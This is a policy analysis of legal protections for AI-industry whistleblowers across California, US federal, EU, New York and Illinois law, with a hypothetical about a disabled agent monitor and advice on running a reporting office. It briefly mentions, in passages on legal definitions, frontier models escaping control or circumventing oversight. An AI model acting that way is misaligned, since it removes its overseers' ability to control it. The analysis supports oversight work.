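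The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the Right to Warn letter. "Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity," they wrote, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Among other things, they asked the companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not to punish employees who went public after other routes had failed. Legislators have since acted on contracts and anonymous reporting, but American AI laws and bills still do not protect an employee who goes to the press.

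### Five regimes compared

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added protections for AI staff to section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which already protected employees in any industry who report violations. The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would be the first federal whistleblower law written for AI. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which works through national laws, has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. New York and Illinois have general whistleblower laws that also protect AI employees.

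| Choice | California | S. 1792 (a bill) | EU | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection? | Any employee for violations; only risk staff for dangers | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Current and former staff, contractors, suppliers' staff, volunteers, board members and others | Current and former employees; contractors who are not themselves employers | Employees, but not genuinely independent contractors |
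| What can they report? | Violations of law; a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk | Violations of federal law; security lapses; failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act, and attempts to hide them | Violations of law; a "substantial and specific danger" to the public | Much the same as New York |
| What must they believe? | "Reasonable cause to believe" | "Reasonably believes" | "Reasonable grounds to believe" | "Reasonably believes" | "Good faith belief" |
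| Whom can they tell? | Managers, the attorney general and federal authorities; other agencies for violations | Managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress | The company or the authorities; the public under certain conditions | Supervisors and public bodies, usually the employer first | Supervisors and government agencies |
| Can a contract remove the right? | No, and the developer may not "enter into" such a contract | No | No | No express rule | Employers may not adopt policies against reporting violations to the government |
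| Who has to prove what? | The employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment; the employer must then show it would have acted anyway | The same | The employer must disprove retaliation once the employee shows a report and a harm | The employer can show that it acted on other grounds | Much the same as New York |
| What can they win? | Court orders during the case, damages and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees | Interim relief and full compensation under national law | Reinstatement, lost pay and sometimes punitive damages | Reinstatement, lost pay and damages |

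Republican US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced S. 1792 on May 15, 2025, with three Democrats and two other Republicans. The bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, lists no action since. In June 2026, Grassley and Democratic Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote.

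A bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, includes its own whistleblower protections. It would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, House members introduced a narrower bill drawn from that draft. It proposes audits and transparency reports, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and Lau and colleagues concluded that efforts to pass binding safeguards had stalled. S. 1792 will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

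Whistleblower groups have supported S. 1792 while opposing a federal override of state AI laws. If an override covered SB 53's whistleblower provisions, employees of AI companies in California could lose some rights that S. 1792 would not replace, including the right to a court order protecting their jobs while a case continues.

### Who counts as an insider

SB 53 limits its protection for reports of danger to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), an article in the San Francisco Public Press, reports that earlier drafts would have protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The final amendment removed most of these people, in an industry where contractors often outnumber employees. One critic told the newspaper that this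 gave companies what they wanted, including less risk of bad publicity.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* partly defends this definition. Staff who manage risks are probably the best judges of them, so their reports should be better informed. The definition may also be wider than it looks, because an information-security engineer arguably addresses the risk that someone will steal a model's weights and cause damage. SB 53 leaves section 1102.5 in place for everyone else. A recruiter who learns that a large developer has broken its published safety framework, hidden a reportable incident or misled the public about catastrophic risk can report this as a violation of law.

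SB 53 also became stronger in some ways after its early drafts. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* criticized one of those drafts for prohibiting restrictive company policies without mentioning individual contracts. The final law covers contracts and lowers the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

The criticism is right about contractors but exaggerated for ordinary employees, though employees' protection depends on how the developer wrote its safety framework. If the framework promises to monitor every internal agent at all times, an employee can report any gap in monitoring as a violation, but if it promises only "appropriate" monitoring, the employee may have nothing to report. The developer can therefore limit its staff's right to report by writing a vague framework. Ganz and Koch, in *SB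 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, think the protections are inadequate as written but that the state could improve them substantially through interpretation.

S. 1792 covers contractors, but it probably leaves out many outside evaluators. It defines an employer as someone who "pays any compensation" to an individual for work. METR's staff at Anthropic work for METR, which took no payment for its assessment of AI research there. If Anthropic removed them for reporting a danger to Congress, they would have trouble showing that Anthropic was their employer.

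Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, propose extending the bill to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. The AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, which both want the bill to pass, published the analysis. It cites the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protected employees of public companies who reported fraud, as an example of the harm a narrow definition can do. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under that law, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014) the Supreme Court held that the law also protected contractors' employees. If the AI bill leaves out evaluators, they could wait just as long for protection.

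### Which dangers qualify

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. This definition excludes a cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help, however much damage it does, and a series of accidents that each kill ten people.

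Legislators had a reason to set a high threshold, since a lower one might protect an employee who sent the government confidential details of every minor bug. But someone who has just found a flaw in a model can rarely estimate how many people it might kill. New York's general law protects reports of significant danger to even one person, according to the Institute for Law & AI, which knows of no similar law with a threshold like California's.

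S. 1792 sets no minimum number of deaths. Its phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, and courts have interpreted that phrase for decades. But S. 1792 protects only reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to such a danger. Gitau and colleagues strongly object to these words, arguing that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that the company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. Courts could take years to decide what "appropriately" means.

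Congress should remove the words. The regulator who receives the report can decide whether the company's response was good enough, and the employee should not lose their job over a disagreement about it. The words do serve a purpose, because an employee who reports a danger the company handled well is not exposing any wrongdoing. For example, a developer might find that a model can help with biological weapons and block that ability before release. The problem is also smaller than Gitau and colleagues suggest, because an employee needs only a reasonable belief that the company failed to respond, not proof.

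S. 1792 also has a gap in that it counts only breaches of federal law as violations. An employee who reported a breach of SB 53 to California's attorney general would therefore need to show a danger or a security lapse to get federal protection. Gitau and colleagues would also count breaches of state AI laws. The bill's rule on security lapses is unusually broad, however. It protects reports of any lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology, whether or not the theft would endanger the public.

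The EU directive protects reports of legal breaches, not reports of danger as such. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk can be a breach. This protection is less useful for a model used only inside the company, which may fall outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose model.

### How sure the reporter must be

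An engineer who sees that a monitor has raised no alerts for a week may conclude that someone has switched it off, when the team has actually moved to another tool. California, New York, S. 1792 and the EU would all protect the engineer if the belief was reasonable given what the engineer knew. Illinois requires only a good-faith belief, which is an easier standard to meet because people can honestly hold unreasonable beliefs.

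Few insiders at frontier developers see the whole company, so a law that protected only correct reports would deter many useful ones. A reasonableness test still lets companies act against employees who make accusations without evidence. Illinois's version gives frightened employees more confidence but also protects some careless reports.

SB 53 uses both standards. Risk staff can use a large developer's anonymous internal channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they also have reasonable cause to believe what they report. The Institute for Law & AI points out that someone could use the channel as the law intends, be identified and fired by the company, and have no claim under SB 53. Using the same standard for the channel and for protection from retaliation would fix this.

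Even a reasonable belief may not be enough if the danger is too remote. Bullock and Arnold think S. 1792 would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. An employee could report that a particular model had escaped its controls in a test, but might have no protection for warning that the company's research will lead to an uncontrollable superintelligence within two years. Many of the concerns behind the Right to Warn letter were closer to the second example.

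### Managers, regulators and journalists

All five regimes protect at least some reports made inside the company. Managers can fix a problem quickly and often know facts that the employee doesn't. But they may have caused the problem, and a company with early warning can destroy evidence. New York usually expects employees to try in good faith to notify their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger or likely destruction of evidence. California, S. 1792 and the EU let employees go straight to the authorities.

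Under SB 53, developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but risk staff who report a danger that breaks no law are protected only if they go to the attorney general or a federal authority. The attorney general has no clear power to act on such a danger. It is also unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, whereas S. 1792 names Congress explicitly. Legislators should choose an office that can act on the reports it receives.

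The largest disagreement is over whether the law should protect people who go to the press. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 protects a public warning like this. Bullock and Arnold think S. 1792 is right to limit protection to reports made to officials or inside the company, because an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. Publishing details of a dangerous ability could also help someone reproduce it.

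Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when earlier reports have failed, when the danger is serious and imminent, or when the employee reasonably believes that official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. They would exclude classified information. They call protecting direct disclosure to the public unprecedented in American law, but that is true of the private sector at most. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with a federal air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to cut marshals from certain flights. Congress could give AI employees a narrower protection that covers disclosing that a danger exists, but not technical details that would help someone exploit it.

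### Contracts that deter people from speaking

S. 1792 provides that its rights "may not be waived or altered by any contract", and rules out agreements that would force a whistleblower into private arbitration first. An employee sued for breaking a non-disclosure agreement could therefore use the law as a defense. But many people who sign such agreements never learn that they are unenforceable, or don't want to risk a lawsuit to prove it. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency, which found that sweeping agreements discourage people from reporting for this reason.

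Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prohibits imposing an agreement that impedes reports to the SEC, even if nobody stays silent because of it. One company paid an $18 million penalty under the rule. In 2024, lawyers for the OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke the commission's rules. But those rules concern securities violations and don't cover AI dangers in general.

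SB 53 is closer to the SEC's approach than S. 1792 is, because a developer violates it simply by entering into a contract that prevents a protected report. But its penalty for violating the whistleblower rules is weak. California's labor commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. By comparison, the state can seek up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own safety framework. Gitau and colleagues propose fines under S. 1792 of up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion.

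### Proving retaliation

Employers rarely admit that they fired someone for speaking up. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those complaints and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and a court might struggle too, because the employer holds most of the evidence about a dismissal.

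SB 53 and S. 1792 both use a two-step test to decide whether an employer unlawfully punished an employee for reporting. The employee must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment, even if it was not the main one. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report. The test in S. 1792 comes from aviation law, and Sarbanes-Oxley uses it too. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee suing under Sarbanes-Oxley need not prove that the employer intended to retaliate.

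The EU directive goes further. Once someone shows that they made a protected report and suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify its action. Gitau and colleagues would add a similar presumption to S. 1792 for any punishment within 90 days of a report, following a California law. An employee expecting dismissal for poor work might rush to file a report, but an employer with earlier records of that work should be able to overcome the presumption.

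### Making up for lost equity

An employee who wins a case under S. 1792 would get their job back, twice their back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. If the Labor Department had not ruled within 180 days, they could take the case to a federal jury. But the bill does not say whether "back pay" includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median annual pay at about $557,000, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Suppose an engineer on that pay receives half of it in equity and loses a year's work. If a court counted only salary, double back pay would be $557,000, which would replace the engineer's lost salary and equity but leave nothing extra to deter the company.

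A company might also take back equity that the engineer had already earned, which is the problem Kokotajlo faced in 2024. Gitau and colleagues think S. 1792 would probably let employees recover it, but courts have often treated claims about the value of equity as speculative. Sayidali and colleagues suggest adding one sentence that explicitly defines taking back equity as retaliation. This would be an easy improvement. Some whistleblower programs also pay rewards, which could make up for losses that a court doesn't compensate.

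Money won after several years is of limited use to employees whose visas depend on their jobs, because they could have to leave the country long before winning. Gitau and colleagues propose letting these employees stay and work for up to two years at a time while their complaints are pending. SB 53 can't change immigration law, but it lets risk staff ask for a court order as soon as they have reasonable cause to claim retaliation. The court must consider whether other employees would be afraid to speak, and an appeal does not suspend the order. An order that keeps someone in their job may also keep their visa valid.

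### The trade-secret objection

A law that protected every disclosure about frontier models would be easy to abuse. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring an employee with access to them. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research, and dangerous technology could spread.

Since 2016, the US Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity covers contractors as well as employees, but not people who give a secret to a journalist, or who disclose one to an official to report a danger that breaks no law.

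That second limit could undermine S. 1792. The bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting and has no clause on trade secrets. If an employee gives a federal agency confidential test results showing that a model is dangerous, but the company has broken no law, the company could argue that the disclosure was itself unlawful and therefore unprotected. A court might well reject this argument, because it would let companies punish most of the useful reports of danger, which Congress is unlikely to have intended. But Congress could remove the doubt by extending the 2016 immunity to any report to the government that S. 1792 protects.

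California's SB 53 exempts risk staff's reports from public-records requests and requires officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets before passing a report to another part of government. EU law treats a report containing trade secrets as lawful if it meets the directive's conditions, and authorities may use those secrets only as far as follow-up requires.

Whistleblowers can also limit the problem themselves by reporting a model's internal name and a few dates instead of copying code. Those details are enough for an official to request the right logs.

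### A contractor reports a disabled monitor

Suppose a contractor checks internal AI agents at a large frontier developer and discovers that someone switched off monitoring of an unreleased model nine days ago. Nobody has been hurt. The contractor tells a manager, who does nothing. A week later the contractor tells a regulator, and a month after that a journalist. The developer then ends the contract.

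In California, the case depends first on whether the contractor is legally an employee. The state's Labor Code generally presumes that a paid worker is an employee unless the company proves three things: the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has their own independent business. Checking AI agents looks like part of an AI developer's usual business, so someone the company calls a contractor may well be an employee. A consultant with several clients might fall under one of the test's exceptions. A consultant who is not an employee would have no claim under SB 53 or section 1102.5 for any of the three reports.

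If the contractor does count as an employee, which protection applies depends on what the developer's safety framework promises. SB 53 requires the framework to cover risks from internal use, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". If it promises constant monitoring, the contractor can report a violation to the manager and to any state agency. If the promise is vague, the contractor must rely on the protection for reports of danger. The job of checking agents probably makes the contractor one of the risk staff, but they would also need reasonable cause to believe that the unmonitored model created a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. They might not have reasonable cause if the model's abilities are modest.

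California's whistleblower laws don't protect the contractor's conversation with the journalist, and that conversation could also weaken the contractor's case about the earlier reports. The developer could argue that it ended the contract because of the leak. It would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so even if the contractor had never gone to the manager or the regulator, but a recent breach of confidentiality might convince a court.

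If S. 1792 were law, it would remove the first obstacle because it covers independent contractors. But if an agency had supplied and paid the contractor, the developer might deny being the employer. The contractor would also need to reasonably believe that the developer had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. The manager's inaction supports that belief. If the manager had switched the monitor back on the same afternoon but refused to investigate the nine missing days, the developer could better argue that it had responded. If the monitor also protected the model's weights from theft, the contractor could avoid that argument by reporting a security lapse. The bill would protect reports to the manager, a regulator or Congress, but not to the journalist.

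New York would probably protect the first two reports if the contractor worked there, had no employees of their own and reasonably believed that the public was in danger. Telling the manager first would satisfy the state's usual requirement to notify the employer. Illinois would protect the same two reports on the basis of a good-faith belief, but only if the contractor was not genuinely independent. Neither state's law covers the report to the journalist.

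In the EU, the contractor's status would matter much less, because the directive covers contractors and people who work for them. But the contractor would need reasonable grounds to believe that the AI Act applied to the model. This would be easier if the developer was preparing the model for release in Europe than if it planned to keep it in-house. The contractor could then tell the manager or go directly to the EU's AI Office.

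EU law might even protect the contractor's conversation with the journalist. Authorities normally have three months to respond to a report, or six in justified cases, and someone who has heard of no appropriate action by then can go public. The contractor waited only a month, so they would have to show reasonable grounds to believe that the breach might pose an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", or that the regulator was unlikely to deal with it or to prevent retaliation. An unmonitored model that can break into other companies' computers might meet the test of imminent danger. For a weaker model, the contractor would have done better to wait for the regulator's answer.

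## Running an office that receives insiders' reports

Even with a strong legal case, the contractor who found the disabled monitor needs somebody to understand what the monitor did, keep the contractor's name secret and get the report to an official who can act. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, quote an AI employee who "had no knowledge of available whistleblower mechanisms" in government and thought that using them would break the company's confidentiality agreements. That fear was probably exaggerated for suspected violations of law, given the 2016 trade-secret immunity, but employees who have never heard of the immunity won't use it.

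Rights can also take too long to enforce. John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing, complained to the Labor Department that the company had retaliated against him for raising safety concerns. Wilson and colleagues report that the investigation took nearly four years. Another three years passed before lawyers questioned Barnett under oath, and he died before they had finished.

### What 30 whistleblowers did

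Beri and Baker's *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026) examines what leads people to report and what holds them back. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US support group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each case, they spent about 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields. Where the record was unclear, they gave a range. For example, employers or others retaliated against at least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers and possibly 20, a rate of 57% to 67%.

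At least 26 of the whistleblowers seem to have had a moral motive, often mixed with others. Ten had a grudge and eight had some financial motive. Nearly all were insiders, mostly mid-level employees or executives, and at least 20 made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. Half first told someone inside the organization, but at least 25 had gone outside it by their last report. Many people who contact a government office will therefore have already complained to a manager, so the company may know who they are and anonymity will protect them less.

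At least 14 of the whistleblowers faced social pressure not to report, 13 feared retaliation and 12 doubted that anyone would act. Their fears were reasonable, because reporting damaged the careers of about half of them and four received death threats.

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office. The office should pay whistleblowers a large share of any penalty, and penalties should exceed what a company gains by breaking the law. The law should forbid retaliation, and the government should offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence. The office should accept anonymous reports, secure its computers, and have enough staff and funding to process reports. To build trust, it should publicize itself through mandatory training and other means, win endorsements from officials and industry leaders, and advise people who are unsure whether to report.

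The study's main weakness, which Beri and Baker acknowledge, is that it includes only people who reported. A moral motive may be just as common among people who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, so the study can't show that such a motive leads people to report. Fear probably matters more than the figures suggest, because the study leaves out people who were too afraid to report. The sample also overrepresents famous whistleblowers, which helps explain why only four sought anonymity. Even in a perfectly representative sample of 30, if 17 people suffered retaliation, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to more than 70%.

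Some of the recommendations rest on evidence from outside the study. Only four of the 30 people in it used a legal process that could have paid them, so it provides little evidence about rewards. It gives stronger support for protecting people who report and for showing them that somebody will act.

### From a first question to a referral

Before reporting anything, the contractor needs to know whether the concern qualifies for protection, whom to tell and what they may lawfully hand over. Lawyers who are separate from the office's investigators should answer these questions in confidence, so that asking doesn't open a case. They can also advise the contractor to use a personal phone, write a dated note of what happened and leave the company's code where it is. Some callers will be distressed. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 people who reported fraud by drug companies, in which half the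 participants described stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

The office needs a way to ask anonymous senders follow-up questions, which a one-way form doesn't allow, because a report that leaves out one date may be useless without it. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* has a secure inbox where people can anonymously answer such questions and track their reports. The office should record as little as possible about the sender, since nobody can steal or subpoena information it never collected. If it does learn a name, it should store the name apart from the report. It should also ask how many other people know the same facts. If only six people can see the monitor's settings, a careless question to the company about them would narrow its suspects to those six.

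Triage means deciding which reports to deal with first. Someone with technical knowledge should read each report within a day or so and judge how bad the harm could be, how soon it could happen and whether the office can check the claim. A report that a powerful model is running unmonitored should come before a report of a misleading sentence in last year's system card, even if the evidence about the system card is better. The office can test whether an anonymous sender is an insider by asking for something outsiders wouldn't know, such as a model's internal name.

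The reviewer should also look for earlier reports about the same problem. Wilson and colleagues describe ten Boeing employees who went public after the death of Joshua Dean, another whistleblower at the company. Each had seen safety hazards, but they didn't know about one another and couldn't put together a full account. A single office could have matched their reports without introducing them to one another.

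The office can begin much of the checking without contacting the developer, by comparing the report with the company's safety framework, incident reports and quarterly risk summaries. When it needs company records, perhaps through an inspection, it should ask for more than the report mentions. Asking for records of every monitoring outage in the past six months hides the contractor's identity much better than asking about nine particular days.

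Checking a claim can expose its source, as happened to Reality Winner, one of the four people in Beri and Baker's sample who sought anonymity. In 2017 the news site The Intercept showed US officials a copy of a classified report to confirm that it was genuine. An internal audit found that six people had printed the report and only one of them, Winner, had emailed the site from a work computer.

The office should handle dangerous technical details separately. An insider's first report should describe the danger without explaining how to reproduce it. If investigators need more, the office can put the technical material on computers with no internet connection and let only a few cleared specialists read it. It should refuse to take model weights and have an official order the company to preserve them. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a formal government channel could ease companies' worries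 about trade secrets, especially if the law protected no other route. Protecting only that channel would go too far, because insiders would have no protected alternative if the office ignored them.

The office should reply to anyone who submits a report, even when it can't reveal much. EU law generally requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days. SB 53 requires large developers to give anyone who uses their internal channel a monthly update on the investigation. A government office could at least say that a specialist has read the report and which agency now has it. This takes little effort and addresses insiders' doubts about whether anyone will act.

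Finally, the office has to refer the case to an authority that can order a fix, such as the state attorney general or the EU's AI Office. It should record who accepted the case and when. If nobody accepts it, the office should take the case back and count it as unresolved.

### Whether to pay for reports

The SEC runs the best-known reward program. It pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The payments come from a fund financed by violators' penalties. The SEC normally pays the full 30% when that is $5 million or less. It can raise an award for someone who reported internally first, and it can cut one for someone who took part in the misconduct or waited too long. In fiscal 2025 it cut eight awards for delay. Without such cuts,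 a reward tied to the penalty could tempt people to wait while the harm grows.

The SEC made 65 whistleblower awards totaling more than $158 million in the year to September 2026, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* gives totals of $600 million for 2023, $255 million for 2024 and $60 million for 2025. A single award of $279 million made up almost half of the 2023 total, so the yearly total is a poor guide to how well the program works.

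Future awards may be smaller because the SEC is imposing smaller penalties. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026. The law firm Orrick (2026) puts the comparable figure for the previous year at about $2.7 billion, excluding a large, long-running fraud case. A percentage reward depends on how hard an agency pursues companies, which whistleblowers can't control.

There is fairly good evidence that rewards bring in more reports. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. Rewards are more available in health care because the government pays many of the bills, and the False Claims Act lets people sue on the government's behalf over fraud and keep part of what they recover. Other differences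 between health care and other industries may also explain some of the gap.

In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied appeals court rulings that made whistleblower lawsuits more rewarding in some parts of the United States than in others. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits. The government joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in settlements. If rewards had mainly attracted weak claims, those shares should have fallen.

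Neither study covers dangers that break no law, and money may affect the reporting of those dangers differently. In a survey experiment with more than 2,000 employees, Feldman and Lobel (2010) found that rewards could be unnecessary or even counterproductive when people already felt a strong moral duty to report. Beri and Baker call the experimental evidence conflicting but still favor rewards. They also warn that companies could cite a very generous program as a reason to resist audits.

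Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act offers whistleblowers rewards. Even if both paid the same percentages as the SEC, the largest possible awards would be small compared with the nearly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI.

| Fine | Reward at 10% to 30% | Share of $2 million in equity |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, the maximum per violation under SB 53 and for a first violation under the RAISE Act | $100,000 to $300,000 | 5% to 15% |
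| $3 million, the maximum for a repeat violation under the RAISE Act | $300,000 to $900,000 | 15% to 45% |
| $50 million, or 1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $5 billion, as Gitau and colleagues propose for S. 1792 | $5 million to $15 million | 250% to 750% |

A $300,000 award is about six months' pay for an Anthropic engineer who earns $557,000 a year. If the SEC's rules applied, a whistleblower whose report led to a single SB 53 fine would get no award, because those rules require the penalty to exceed $1 million.

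The reward is also uncertain. If an insider sees a one-in-five chance that a report will lead to a $1 million fine, and the award is at most 30% of the fine, the expected award is at most $60,000 (0.2 × 0.3 × $1 million). At the same odds and maximum share, the fine would have to be about $33 million to offset a certain loss of $2 million.

Percentage rewards therefore make little sense under the current state laws. They also pay nothing when someone reports a danger that doesn't involve breaking the law, since there is no fine to share. It would be better to replace the income and equity that people lose by making a useful report, whether or not anyone pays a fine. A levy on frontier developers could finance this. Congress could add SEC-style rewards later if it adopted much larger penalties.

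### The channels open to AI insiders

| Channel | Who can use it | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company hotlines | Staff, and often contractors | They can get a problem fixed quickly | The company investigates itself |
| EU AI Office's tool | People with a professional link to an AI provider | Anonymous two-way contact with a regulator | It covers only suspected breaches of the AI Act |
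| California's attorney general | Employees, within the limits of state law | The law protects reports made there | There is no clear power to act on a danger that breaks no law |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Any member of the public | It also receives the companies' own incident reports | Risk staff who report a lawful danger there may have no protection |
| Independent support groups | Anyone | Advice before a person commits to reporting | They can't make a company answer |

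Companies' commitments on internal reporting vary widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on how far their published frameworks encourage staff to speak up. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. Most of the others scored 10% or less. These scores measure what companies promise, and a company could treat its staff better or worse than its framework suggests.

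Anthropic earned its score by letting staff anonymously report breaches of its safety framework to its Responsible Scaling Officer. It also promised protection from retaliation and a route to the board for reports about that officer. In November 2025 it still had no public whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). It has since published one on breaches of its framework. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) welcomed more detail but was unsure how far the policy covered research partners and contract workers. At that point four of the six major AI companies still published no policy.

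OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* covers far more reports than SB 53 protects. It accepts any good-faith concern that the company's models could harm customers, other people or society, and it applies to interns and contract workers as well as employees. But Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that reports go through the company's legal team, which would also defend OpenAI if the whistleblower later sued.

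The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies, asks whether the people who receive reports can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. This suggests a better arrangement, since a hotline isn't worth much if the chief executive can block an investigation into their own conduct.

The EU's whistleblower tool opened at the end of November 2025 to employees, contractors, shareholders and managers (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Legal protection against retaliation for these reports began only on August 2, 2026 (Creatives Unite 2025, *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*). For the eight months in between, the Commission was inviting reports that EU whistleblower law did not yet fully protect, so anonymity was especially important. Members of the public have to use a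 separate channel and give their names (European Commission, *AI Act Complaints Tool*). Separating the two channels should keep many ordinary complaints out of the whistleblower inbox.

Independent groups are most useful before an insider files a report. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders put a question to outside experts without revealing confidential information. Psst.org, another nonprofit, lets people deposit information securely and looks for others with similar concerns, a kind of matching the Boeing employees lacked. The Information reported that when AIWI asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

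Outsiders have had little way to tell how much insiders use these channels. In 2025 no major AI company published figures on its system's use or results, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, the text of AIWI's campaign. SB 53 will provide some data by requiring California's attorney general to publish, from January 2027, an annual anonymized summary of the reports from risk staff that the office has reviewed.

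### Figures that would reveal a failing office

Few reports could mean that companies are behaving well or that their staff are afraid. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) found that US companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. Companies that hear about problems early may be better at fixing them, so an office shouldn't take a lack of reports as a sign that a company is behaving well.

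An anonymous annual survey of AI staff would help explain why the office receives few reports. It should ask whether people know about the office, whether they trust it, and whether they saw something serious in the past year and kept quiet. Suppose 5% of 10,000 employees say they saw a serious danger, but the office received only 20 reports. Even if each report came from a different one of those 500 people, 96% of them never contacted the office.

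Too many reports can be as damaging as too few. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. The same two sent more than 14,000 of roughly 25,000 the year before. The total rose by 8%, but excluding those two senders, it rose by more than a third. An office should therefore publish the number of separate senders as well as the number of reports. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC had only 30 to 50 people to sort its tips. With 40 people, each would have had about 675 tips to read in 2025.

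An AI office would have far fewer insiders who might report to it, but AI makes it easy for outsiders to produce plausible reports. Law360's *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* describes a flood of new False Claims Act complaints from people using AI to search public data. False reports delay true ones even when they fail. Beri and Baker argue that false reports do little harm unless they succeed, which is true of their effect on whether companies obey the law but not of this delay. The office should track the typical and longest waits before a specialist reads a report, and the share of urgent reports that waited more than a day.

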